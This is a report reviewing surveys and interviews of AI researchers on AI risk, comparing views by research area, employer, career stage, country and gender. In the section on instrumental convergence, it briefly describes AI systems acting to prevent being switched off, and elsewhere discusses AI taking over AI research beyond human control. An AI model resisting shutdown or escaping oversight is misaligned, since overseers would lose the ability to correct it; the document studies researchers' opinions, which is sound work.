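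The academics and the people in industry were never more than about 0.4 points apart, so the clear division is between people who work on AI safety and people who do not. That division is weak evidence about research areas in general, because people often go into safety research after deciding that the danger is serious. Field's categories also would not show a difference between, say, vision and robotics, because researchers in both would appear under "academic" or "industry".

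### Tools and agents

According to Field, AI experts hold one of two world views. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. They also want AGI sooner. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

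Field identified these views from correlations between answers, linking two answers when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. For example, respondents who wanted AGI "soon" gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built.

But correlations don't show that people fall into two camps. Taller people tend to be heavier, yet people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. AI researchers might likewise be spread along a line from "tool" to "agent", with many in between. As the first section noted, at least a fifth of Field's sample agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them, which doesn't fit neatly into either world view.

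Field relates the split to a distinction made by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. An engineering approach to AI safety starts from problems in existing systems and expects some of them to get worse. A philosophical approach reasons about very advanced systems, using thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. This suggests that views could differ between research areas because people who fix failures in existing systems might find the tool view more natural. Field's survey can't test that idea because it did not record respondents' technical specialities.

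### Does knowing the arguments make researchers worry?

Field also tested respondents' knowledge of AI safety terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI told to cure malaria and an AI told to run a warehouse would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave them the goal of surviving.

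At least 37% of experts had heard of this term, not 21% as reported in Field's abstract. The 21% are those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little.

| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values) | 47% | 33% |
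| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

Respondents who knew these terms were less sceptical. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

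Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Those familiar with the term were also less likely to believe that future AIs will be mere tools (29% against 41%), but only about 23 people knew it well or fairly well, so the 12-point gap could easily be chance.

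The correlation has at least three possible explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may read the arguments. Or the sample may have combined fellows of an AI safety programme, who know the vocabulary and are worried, with other researchers, who are less likely to know it or to be worried.

A rough calculation shows how much the third explanation could do by itself. Suppose familiarity and scepticism were unrelated *within* each group. The difference between the groups would still produce a correlation of

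*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂ / (*s*₁ × *s*₂)

Here *p* is the share of safety researchers, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between the groups in average familiarity and average scepticism, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two measures. Safety researchers were 9.3% of the sample and rated the "overstated" statement about 1.76 points lower than academics and people in industry did, and the standard deviation of those ratings was 1.19. If safety researchers also scored 2 points higher on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and its standard deviation was 1.3, the result is 0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × (−1.76) / (1.3 × 1.19), or about −0.19. On these assumptions, the eight safety researchers could account for most of the observed correlation of −0.23.

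Field ran one experiment that could separate cause from effect. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, then rated the same nine statements again. Three of the texts were an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of near-term AI. The fourth, the baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect.

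This is evidence against the idea that a brief explanation wins sceptics over. It is weaker evidence against a slower effect of learning, because the reading took less than five minutes and each text had only about 22 readers. Some readers' comments point to real disagreement. One wrote that there was "no evidence", and others objected to predicting AI's future by extending a trend on a graph. More exposure to the same arguments might not change their minds.

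People can also think of an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Gaps in specialised vocabulary are common throughout AI. For example, 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in the theory of machine learning. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly *less* about ordinary machine learning concepts. A sceptic could reverse Field's reasoning and argue that people worry because they don't know enough about how the systems work.

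Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own result. Thinking more about advanced AI presumably improves a person's forecasts, but people may also think about it more because they are already worried.

### Language researchers in 2022

The largest survey of a single area covers natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers between May and June 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. All had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The team calculated that 6,323 people met this condition, so about 5% of them responded.

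The survey asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. The survey offered no neutral option, and the figure excludes people who called the question ill-posed or felt too poorly informed to answer.

This result can't be meaningfully compared with the 38% of Grace and colleagues' respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The percentages are very close, but the questions are too different. "Plausible" has no fixed probability, so one person might agree at 1% and another disagree at 5%. The outcomes also differ, since a nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people without causing human extinction. Two populations with identical views could therefore have produced quite different percentages.

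Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and would have agreed with milder wording, so Michael and colleagues concluded that the 36% figure understates serious concern about AI's negative effects. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions, because people choose the training data, the design and where to use the system.

The results may also have depended on who saw the survey. It spread partly through social media, and 37% of respondents had heard of it on Twitter. If heavy Twitter users had seen more arguments about AI risk, their answers could have differed from those of the field as a whole. People in the United States also made up a larger share of respondents (58%) than of the members of the field's professional association (35%).

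Still, the survey shows how much opinion can vary within one area. Respondents split 58% to 42% on whether understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 23% thought both that an AI catastrophe was plausible and that their field's future effect on the world would be good. Michael and colleagues looked for patterns across all the answers, but the strongest, about the value of building ever larger models, explained only 11.7% of the variation. They warn against reducing the field to a few opposing camps.

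One of the weaker patterns also complicates Field's picture of worried researchers. People who thought a catastrophe was possible also tended to doubt the scientific value of much NLP research and to think that work on explaining AI systems is on the wrong track. Some people may agree with the statement about nuclear war because they fear AI will become extremely capable, and others because they fear people will trust systems that don't work well.

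Michael and colleagues also asked about specialities within NLP, such as translation or text generation, and at least 20 respondents chose each one. No speciality appears in their list of the ten strongest links between a respondent's background and an answer, but that doesn't rule out large differences. With a group of 20 in a sample of 327, even a gap of 30 percentage points would give a correlation of only about 0.15, which is too weak to appear in the list.

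### Leaders in AI safety in 2026

People selected for their interest in existential risk can give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in most versions of Grace and colleagues' question.

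The poll did not limit the question to AI, so part of the difference could come from other dangers. One respondent had mostly been thinking of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. But the main difficulty is the sample, which the organisers acknowledge probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve dedicated work.

One critic went further and argued that the organisers chose guests partly because they agreed with a particular circle's ideas, and then gave them memos by prominent members of that circle. An organiser accepted that this could have had some effect but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. Another attendee thought only about half of five schools of thought on existential risk were reasonably well represented. People who study AI's present harms were also unlikely to attend a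 summit on existential security.

Even this group, which gave high estimates of existential risk, disagreed about which risks to work on. On average, respondents slightly favoured spending less of their community's resources on the danger of AI systems seizing power by themselves, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. But 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

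### The missing comparison

There are no separate figures on catastrophic risk for vision, robotics, theory or reinforcement learning comparable to the 36% for language. An informative comparison would use the same question in all five areas at the same time, because differences in wording or date could otherwise look like differences between areas.

Such a survey would also need nearly 400 people in each area, or about 2,000 across all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 40% in one area and 50% in another. Grace and colleagues had 2,704 answers to their long-run question. That would be enough if the five areas were about equally represented, but smaller areas would probably have too few respondents.

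The areas also overlap. Some, such as reinforcement learning, are methods, while others, such as robotics, are defined by what researchers want a machine to do, so someone who trains robots by trial and error belongs to both. In the NLP survey, where respondents could choose several specialities, the shares choosing each of the five most popular added up to 151%. Allowing only one answer would force people who work in several areas into a single one, while allowing several would count their opinions more than once.

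## Do researchers at frontier companies see more risk than academics?

Researchers at frontier companies seem more worried than academics about one risk, that AI will take over AI research and then improve faster than people can control. There is little evidence that they are more worried about AI in general. In larger studies, company and university researchers give similar answers to most questions, but those studies either include few people from frontier companies or don't report their answers separately.

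The best evidence on frontier companies comes from the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, who counted five companies as frontier: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

### Interviews about automated AI research

The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They were about AI systems that can contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models. Such a system could help build a better successor, which could build a still better one, until progress no longer depended on people. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

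| Employer | Participants | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier company (current) | 7 | Research scientists |
| Frontier company (former) | 4 | Research scientists |
| University | 9 | Three professors, one postdoctoral fellow, five PhD students |
| Other industry | 3 | Two research scientists at large technology companies, one startup founder |
| Nonprofit | 2 | One forecasting researcher, one research scientist |

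Of the 25 participants, 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants described it as a danger that makes other dangers worse, because it speeds up progress in all of AI's abilities at once. In 17, they feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Six participants worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lasting lead.

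Field and colleagues report that the participants with little concern about automated research were mostly academics. However, all but five participants ranked it among the top risks, so at least four of the nine academics did.

Participants also differed by employer on whether the path to automated research is clear. Most at frontier companies thought that steady improvement of existing methods would be enough. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce an idea that changes the direction of a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. Former company researchers had mixed views, and most people elsewhere in industry and at nonprofits saw major obstacles. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that,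 across all employers, 12 of the 21 participants with a clear position expected current trends to continue until AI could match human researchers.

Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one frontier company researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden take-off. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the other 16 expressed such doubts.

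Researchers who see a clear path to advanced AI don't necessarily think it is dangerous. Field describes participants disagreeing about whether AI could improve itself far beyond human ability and, separately, about whether that would be good or bad. Two colleagues at the same company might both expect automated research within three years, but one might hope for faster medical progress while the other fears a loss of control. Researchers at different employers differed most clearly on what AI will be able to do.

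### How participants explained the divide

Participants gave several reasons why researchers at companies and universities view automated research differently. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched AI improve for years and had seen earlier arguments against further progress turn out to be false. Others said that people who already believe in the technology often leave universities to work on it at a frontier company.

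Some explanations concerned academic culture. AI has a long history of broken promises, and peer review rewards people who find faults. One professor summed up the attitude as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics might fear losing their funding. By contrast, all participants at the companies reported regular discussions of the subject, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions.

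More sceptical participants said that frontier companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do or soon will do, because they depend on investors.

Whom to believe depends on which of these explanations is right. If company researchers expect more because they have seen more, outsiders should move towards their view. If investors' expectations have shaped their view, outsiders should discount it. And if academics keep quiet to avoid ridicule, the two groups may disagree less in private than in public. The four former employees are useful here because they have seen a company's progress from inside and no longer work there, but four people with mixed views can't settle the matter.

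### What groups of seven and nine can show

By the formula in the first section, a gap of less than about 49 percentage points between groups of seven and nine could be due to chance. The largest gap consistent with the 20 out of 25 is 56 points, which would require all five remaining participants to be academics (seven of seven company researchers against four of nine academics). If one of the five belonged to neither group, the largest possible gap would be 44 points. The formula is only approximate for such small groups, and it assumes random samples, which these were not.

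Field and colleagues looked for people who had thought about the subject. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops on related research. The other ten came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Some of those contacts came from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme in AI safety research that also funded the study.

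This recruitment could have distorted the comparison in either direction. Academics who write about self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than most academics do, which would make the gap look too small. Company researchers with links to a safety programme may be more worried than their colleagues, which would make the gap look too large. The published list of participants gives their roles and types of employer but not how the team found them, so readers can't check for either bias.

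Five of the nine academics were PhD students, while all seven company participants were research scientists, so some of the difference between the groups could reflect career stage rather than employer.

Sorting the answers added uncertainty. Field alone drew up the categories, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed. For the comparisons by employer, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read each anonymised interview and classify the participant's position. The published example prompt includes the participant's type of employer. If the other prompts did too, Claude could have read an ambiguous answer as more sceptical because it came from an academic. Leaving the employer out of the prompts would have prevented this.

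The way participants' answers are sorted into categories can change the results considerably. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies increasingly to keep their most capable research systems for internal use. But the comparison by employer lists only ten participants under "expects internal", with six under "nuanced", four under "expects public" and five without a clear position. Both counts may be reasonable, but they are based on different criteria.

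### Company researchers in a survey of thousands

O'Donovan and colleagues had far more respondents and found only modest differences between sectors. About 23% of their respondents worked in industry or the public sector. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which suggests that they were, if anything, less concerned than academics.

Company researchers were also somewhat more likely to name hype or jobs as their greatest worry, and less likely to name the environment:

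| Answer | Companies | Universities and research organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest worry: hype | 7% | 4% |
| Greatest worry: jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Greatest worry: environment | 0% | 2% |
| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 43% | 47% |

The differences on hype and the environment are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference on jobs is weaker, because about 50 categories of worry were compared, and two or three would pass the usual significance test by chance alone.

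They found no significant difference between sectors on training data or on whether most people fail to understand AI's risks, and they did not report one on existential risk. A gap of about 1.5 percentage points in the share naming existential risk would normally have been significant in a sample this size, so if they tested that category, company and university researchers must have named it about equally often.

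### Why both results can be true

In a large survey, "industry" can include people who improve a bank's fraud detection, build vision software for tractors or train frontier models. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how many of their company respondents trained frontier models, but it was probably a small minority.

Even a large difference at frontier companies could go undetected in such a sample. Suppose one in ten company respondents worked at a frontier company, and 60% of those frontier researchers held a view that 30% of all other researchers held. Then 33% of all company respondents would hold it (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30), just 3 points more than at universities. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, even in a survey of 4,260 people.

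The studies also asked different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about AI's risks as a whole, while Field and colleagues spent most of an hour on a single scenario, automated AI research. A company researcher can consider that scenario a severe danger and still believe that the public worries too much about AI, because news coverage exaggerates the faults of existing products. More than a year also passed between the survey and the interviews.

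The clear division in Field's earlier survey was between safety researchers and everyone else, which fits this account. What researchers work on may matter more than whether they work for a company or a university, although some frontier companies employ many safety researchers.

### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

The 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, mentioned in the second section, also found few differences between sectors in how much respondents trusted the organisations that develop and govern AI. For the survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people in September and October 2019. Each respondent was shown five organisations from a longer list and rated how far they would trust each one to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

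| Organisation | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| United Nations | 1.77 | 1.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.55 | 1.21 |
| DeepMind | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| Google | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Facebook | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Government of the country where they do research | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| Military of the country where they do research | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Academic and industry researchers both trusted scientific and international organisations most. They rated the leading AI developers between "not too much trust" and "a fair amount", and trusted militaries less. Industry researchers did not trust AI companies noticeably more than academics did. Only 19 industry researchers rated OpenAI, so the lower score they gave it could easily be due to chance. The gap on scientific organisations is less easily explained by chance, but it is one of about 20 comparisons. After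 adjusting for background and for which organisations people rated, Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between workplace and trust.

Overall, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, with no significant difference by type of employer. Academics and industry researchers also gave almost the same importance to keeping AI systems safe and in line with human values (2.36 and 2.38 respectively, again out of 3).

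These results are now mainly of historical interest. The survey came three years before ChatGPT, and a researcher who trusted OpenAI in 2019 was judging a much smaller organisation. Some people also worked in both sectors and so belonged to both groups, which would have made any difference between the groups look smaller.

### Forecasts by type of expert

A more recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes the panel and its first three rounds. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy.

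The institute compared each pair of these four groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference. At the threshold it used, about 20 would do so by chance if the groups held identical views, so large differences between the groups are unlikely. The other 12 could reflect small real differences, but the same people answered many related questions, so one unusual group of forecasters could produce several significant results at once.

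This counts against the idea that people in the AI industry generally expect faster progress than other experts, but it doesn't show that researchers at frontier companies expect the same progress as academics. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), and the institute did not publish separate results for them. In addition, the comparison covered forecasts of progress, not harm.

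The *leaders* of frontier companies did expect much faster progress than the panel. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The panel's median forecast was that white-collar employment in the United States would grow 2% by 2030. Its members gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by 2040.

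The institute also used a question about three scenarios for 2030 to contrast the panel with company leaders. It asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute at first misleadingly reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress, rather than an expected share of panel members.

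In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to agree almost unanimously on which scenario occurred. Her single best guess for the "rapid" vote is then close to 0%, but her average across the possible outcomes is about 23%. The question did not specify which number to give. Bouchard also thought that even the "slow" scenario described a lot of progress, which could have raised people's answers.

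Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question. He argued that predictions of other people's judgements can stand in for probabilities and that they let the institute reward accurate forecasters. But he agreed that the report should make clear that the experts were choosing the *best-matching* scenario. By 2 December 2025, the institute had reworded the report and its announcement to describe the figures as predicted shares of the panel. The correction affects estimates of how much the average expert doubts rapid progress, but not the finding that the four groups gave similar forecasts.

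### How expectations of speed affect estimates of risk

Researchers who expect faster progress may see more risk for that reason alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about catastrophe, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid.

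Suppose a company researcher and an academic both accept those two figures and, to keep the example simple, consider only the slow and rapid scenarios. The company researcher thinks rapid progress is 80% likely, and the academic thinks it is 20% likely. Their overall estimates of catastrophe would be:

- Company researcher: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%
- Academic: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The company researcher's estimate is more than twice as high, even though the two agree completely on how dangerous each scenario would be. The divide that Field and colleagues describe could produce different risk estimates in the same way, since it is mainly about what AI will soon be able to do. The institute's published summary does not separate the catastrophe estimates by type of expert, so nobody can yet check this against the panel's answers.

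### Milestones reached since the interviews

Field and colleagues asked participants what would show that automated AI research was close. In August 2026, Field reported that AI had since passed some of the milestones the participants named. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced models that match the best human contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company Sakana had released an "AI Scientist" that runs experiments and writes papers, some of which passed peer review at workshops. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had built an agent that changes the code for training a model, runs the training, keeps or discards the change, and tries again.

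The first of these was not entirely new, because one participant had already cited the competition results in an interview. The list also leaves out harder milestones. For example, one PhD student wanted to see an AI system propose a new training method and show that it works on a large model.

Experts outside the interviews also underestimated recent progress. In late 2025, the panel's median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that a model reached 33% soon after the forecasting round closed. This fits the company researchers' claim that outsiders are slow to notice how fast AI is improving, although the panel included some company researchers.

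According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the share of experts who thought AI's effect by 2040 would most likely be comparable to that of electricity rose from 38% in summer 2025 to 53% in April and May 2026, among those who answered both rounds. Field and colleagues have not published a second round of interviews, so it is unknown whether the academics who saw major obstacles in 2025 still do.

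## Do career stage, country and gender matter?

Researchers' country and gender are linked to some of their attitudes to AI, but career stage is linked to hardly any. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect advanced AI sooner than others, and women in the field are much less enthusiastic about AI than men. There is still only weak evidence that any of the three affects how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

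### Career stage

Younger researchers might worry more about AI, if only because they will live with it for longer. Neither of the two largest surveys reports views on risk by age, so any test of this idea has to use substitutes such as years in the field, PhD start date or citation count.

Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citations significantly affected when respondents expected HLMI. But the groups compared were the small ones mentioned in the first section, so even a gap as large as the 11 years between regions, described below, could have gone undetected.

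On expected harm, they report the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at least a 5% chance:

| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
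| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

The last three rows offer some support for the idea that newcomers worry more. The typical respondent had worked in their area for five years. If about half the sample therefore belongs in the "at least 5 years" row, the other half must have averaged about 61% for the overall figure to be 57.8%. That would be 13 points above the figure for people with 20 years' experience.

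The citation figures suggest the opposite. Respondents with at least 100 citations were more likely than the whole sample to give 5% or more, so those with fewer citations, who are mostly junior, must have been less likely to. Answers showed almost no difference by PhD start date, except among the small group who started by 2003.

All of these gaps could be due to chance. The groups overlap, since anyone with 10,000 citations is also counted among those with 100, and Grace and colleagues don't report group sizes or statistical tests. The citation counts and PhD dates probably come from the 369 respondents whose public profiles the team looked up. Even a figure based on all 369 would have a margin of error of 5 points. If 40 people had spent 20 years in their field, the margin for that row would be about 15 points. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is fair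 as long as it isn't taken to mean that seniority had no effect.

Highly cited researchers were less likely to reply to the survey. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem in 2019, when respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) If senior and junior researchers hold similar views, a shortage of senior ones has little effect on the overall results. The 59.0% among people with at least 1,000 citations is reassuringly close to 57.8%, although it can't show what the senior researchers who didn't reply think.

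### How employer can create a gap between juniors and seniors

Junior and senior researchers differ in ways other than experience, such as where they work, and one of those differences could produce a gap in their views (confounding). So even a real gap wouldn't show that experience changes people's minds.

Take an invented survey of 200 junior and 200 senior researchers, who work either at frontier companies or at universities. It asks whether they are worried about AI taking over AI research:

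| Employer | Worried juniors | Worried seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 60 of 150 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Universities | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Total | 70 of 200 (35%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

Juniors and seniors at the same kind of employer are equally worried. Juniors are more worried overall, by 10 points (bottom row), only because three quarters of them work at companies, where worry is more common, while three quarters of the seniors work at universities.

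The 10-point difference is still useful for choosing whom to invite to a workshop on AI risk, because more of the juniors are worried. But the table doesn't support a prediction that today's juniors will stop worrying as they gain experience.

If young people join frontier companies because they are worried about AI, their choice of employer partly reflects their views, so controlling for employer would also remove part of the difference the survey was meant to find.

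In the 2023 survey, respondents in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar outcome, 5%, so employer is an unlikely confounder. Research area, country and gender could still be confounders. Grace and colleagues mostly compared one characteristic at a time, so their published results don't show how large each gap would be with the other characteristics held constant.

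### Country and expected timing

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. Grace and colleagues give a figure only for 2023, and it compares people educated in Asia with all other respondents. Those educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier, a large difference given that the sample as a whole gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years.

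The difference between regions of education is the best supported in this section. It appeared in three separate survey rounds, and the 2023 comparison included 624 people educated in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. Question wording changed forecasts even more, but the team assigned the wordings at random, so they should have affected all regions about equally.

This comparison groups researchers by where they took their first degree, so someone who studied in Beijing and has worked in California for 15 years counts as Asian. "Asia" also combines China, India, Japan, Iran and many other countries whose researchers may disagree with each other. The reason for the gap is unknown. People educated in Asia may expect faster progress, or they may work in different research areas or be newer to the field.

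### Country and expected harm

Expecting HLMI sooner did not go with a darker view of its results. These are the median probabilities by region of first degree:

| Outcome | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| *If HLMI exists, its long-run effect will be:* | | |
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
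| *AI will cause extinction or similar* | 10% | 5% |

Respondents educated in Asia were slightly more hopeful on the long-run question and gave the worst outcome the same 5% chance. But their median answer to the direct question about extinction was 10%, twice that of respondents educated in North America and Europe.

This may be partly because the long-run question included the assumption that HLMI will exist, while the direct question did not. If people educated in Asia are more confident that HLMI is coming, they would give higher answers to the direct question even if they thought HLMI was no more dangerous than other respondents did.

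The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51 people in a group of 101 answer 5% and the other 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If one person then switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. Grace and colleagues report no statistical test of the regional difference on extinction, and they say only that region affected answers "somewhat".

### What interviewees said about China and Europe

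In the 2025 interviews about automated AI research, participants who knew Chinese research communities said that doubt about an intelligence explosion was widespread there. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't think one is possible, and described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money. Participants also described scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom, which one PhD student contrasted with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset".

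These remarks are anecdotes, and Field and colleagues call their international findings speculative. The remarks need not contradict the finding that people educated in Asia expect HLMI sooner, because they concern different people and a different question. Most Weibo users are not AI researchers, while the researchers in the 2023 survey had all published at leading international venues. A person can also expect machines to outperform humans within 20 years but doubt that the machines will then improve themselves explosively.

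A survey of researchers in China, conducted in Chinese, would be much better evidence, but no such survey from 2025 or 2026 has been found. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed some researchers in China in 2024. Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country where they worked, 25% were in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The roughly 300 respondents in China are enough for a margin of error of about 6 points on a yes-or-no question. However, the paper compares only the United Kingdom's researchers with the rest, and they did not differ substantially on any major issue.

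Language limits what even a full breakdown by country could show. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English and sampled people who had published in English. Grace and colleagues also used venues that publish in English. Both surveys therefore leave out researchers who write only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and the English-only questionnaire may have discouraged others who read English papers but prefer not to give opinions in English. The remaining respondents are probably those most familiar with American and British debates about AI. If so, the surveys understate how much views differ between countries.

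### Gender

The largest gap between men and women is in general enthusiasm for AI. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). All lived in the United States and had written papers for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences.

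| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 81% | 64% |
| Would like more control over AI in their own lives | 54% | 67% |
| Very or extremely concerned about less human connection | 35% | 45% |
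| AI's designers take women's views into account well | 50% | 27% |

Judging from the overall results, roughly a quarter of the experts were women, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the 27-point gap in the first row. Women also worried more than men about misuse of data, bias and inaccurate information, but roughly as much about job losses and impersonation. Even so, more women were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned.

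Type of employer can't explain much of the gap between men and women. According to the Pew Research Center, 63% of experts at private companies expected AI's effect on the country to be positive, compared with 55% at universities. If men and women with the same kind of employer held identical views, the gap would be only 8 points even if every man worked at a company and every woman at a university.

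Research topic could explain more of the gender gap. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. If a larger share of the women than of the men studied AI's harms, some of the gap would reflect their work. But topic probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because there is also one among the American public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect.

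O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for their one greatest worry about AI, and 8% of women and 4% of men named bias. The sample included about 770 women (18%), so this gap is unlikely to be chance, even though the survey had about 50 categories of worry. Nearly all respondents wanted regulators to consider how AI affects different groups, and women felt more strongly about this than men. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected something like this from earlier work in feminist sociology, which argues that people in marginalised groups notice different problems because of their position. They report no difference between men and women on existential risk.

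In the 2023 survey, women generally expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI than men did, both good and bad. Grace and colleagues mention no link between gender and expected timing. The less extreme expectations fit the Pew figures if some women are less enthusiastic because they doubt that AI will be as powerful as its supporters claim. Someone with that doubt would give lower probabilities to both a golden age and extinction, but might still worry a great deal about biased hiring software.

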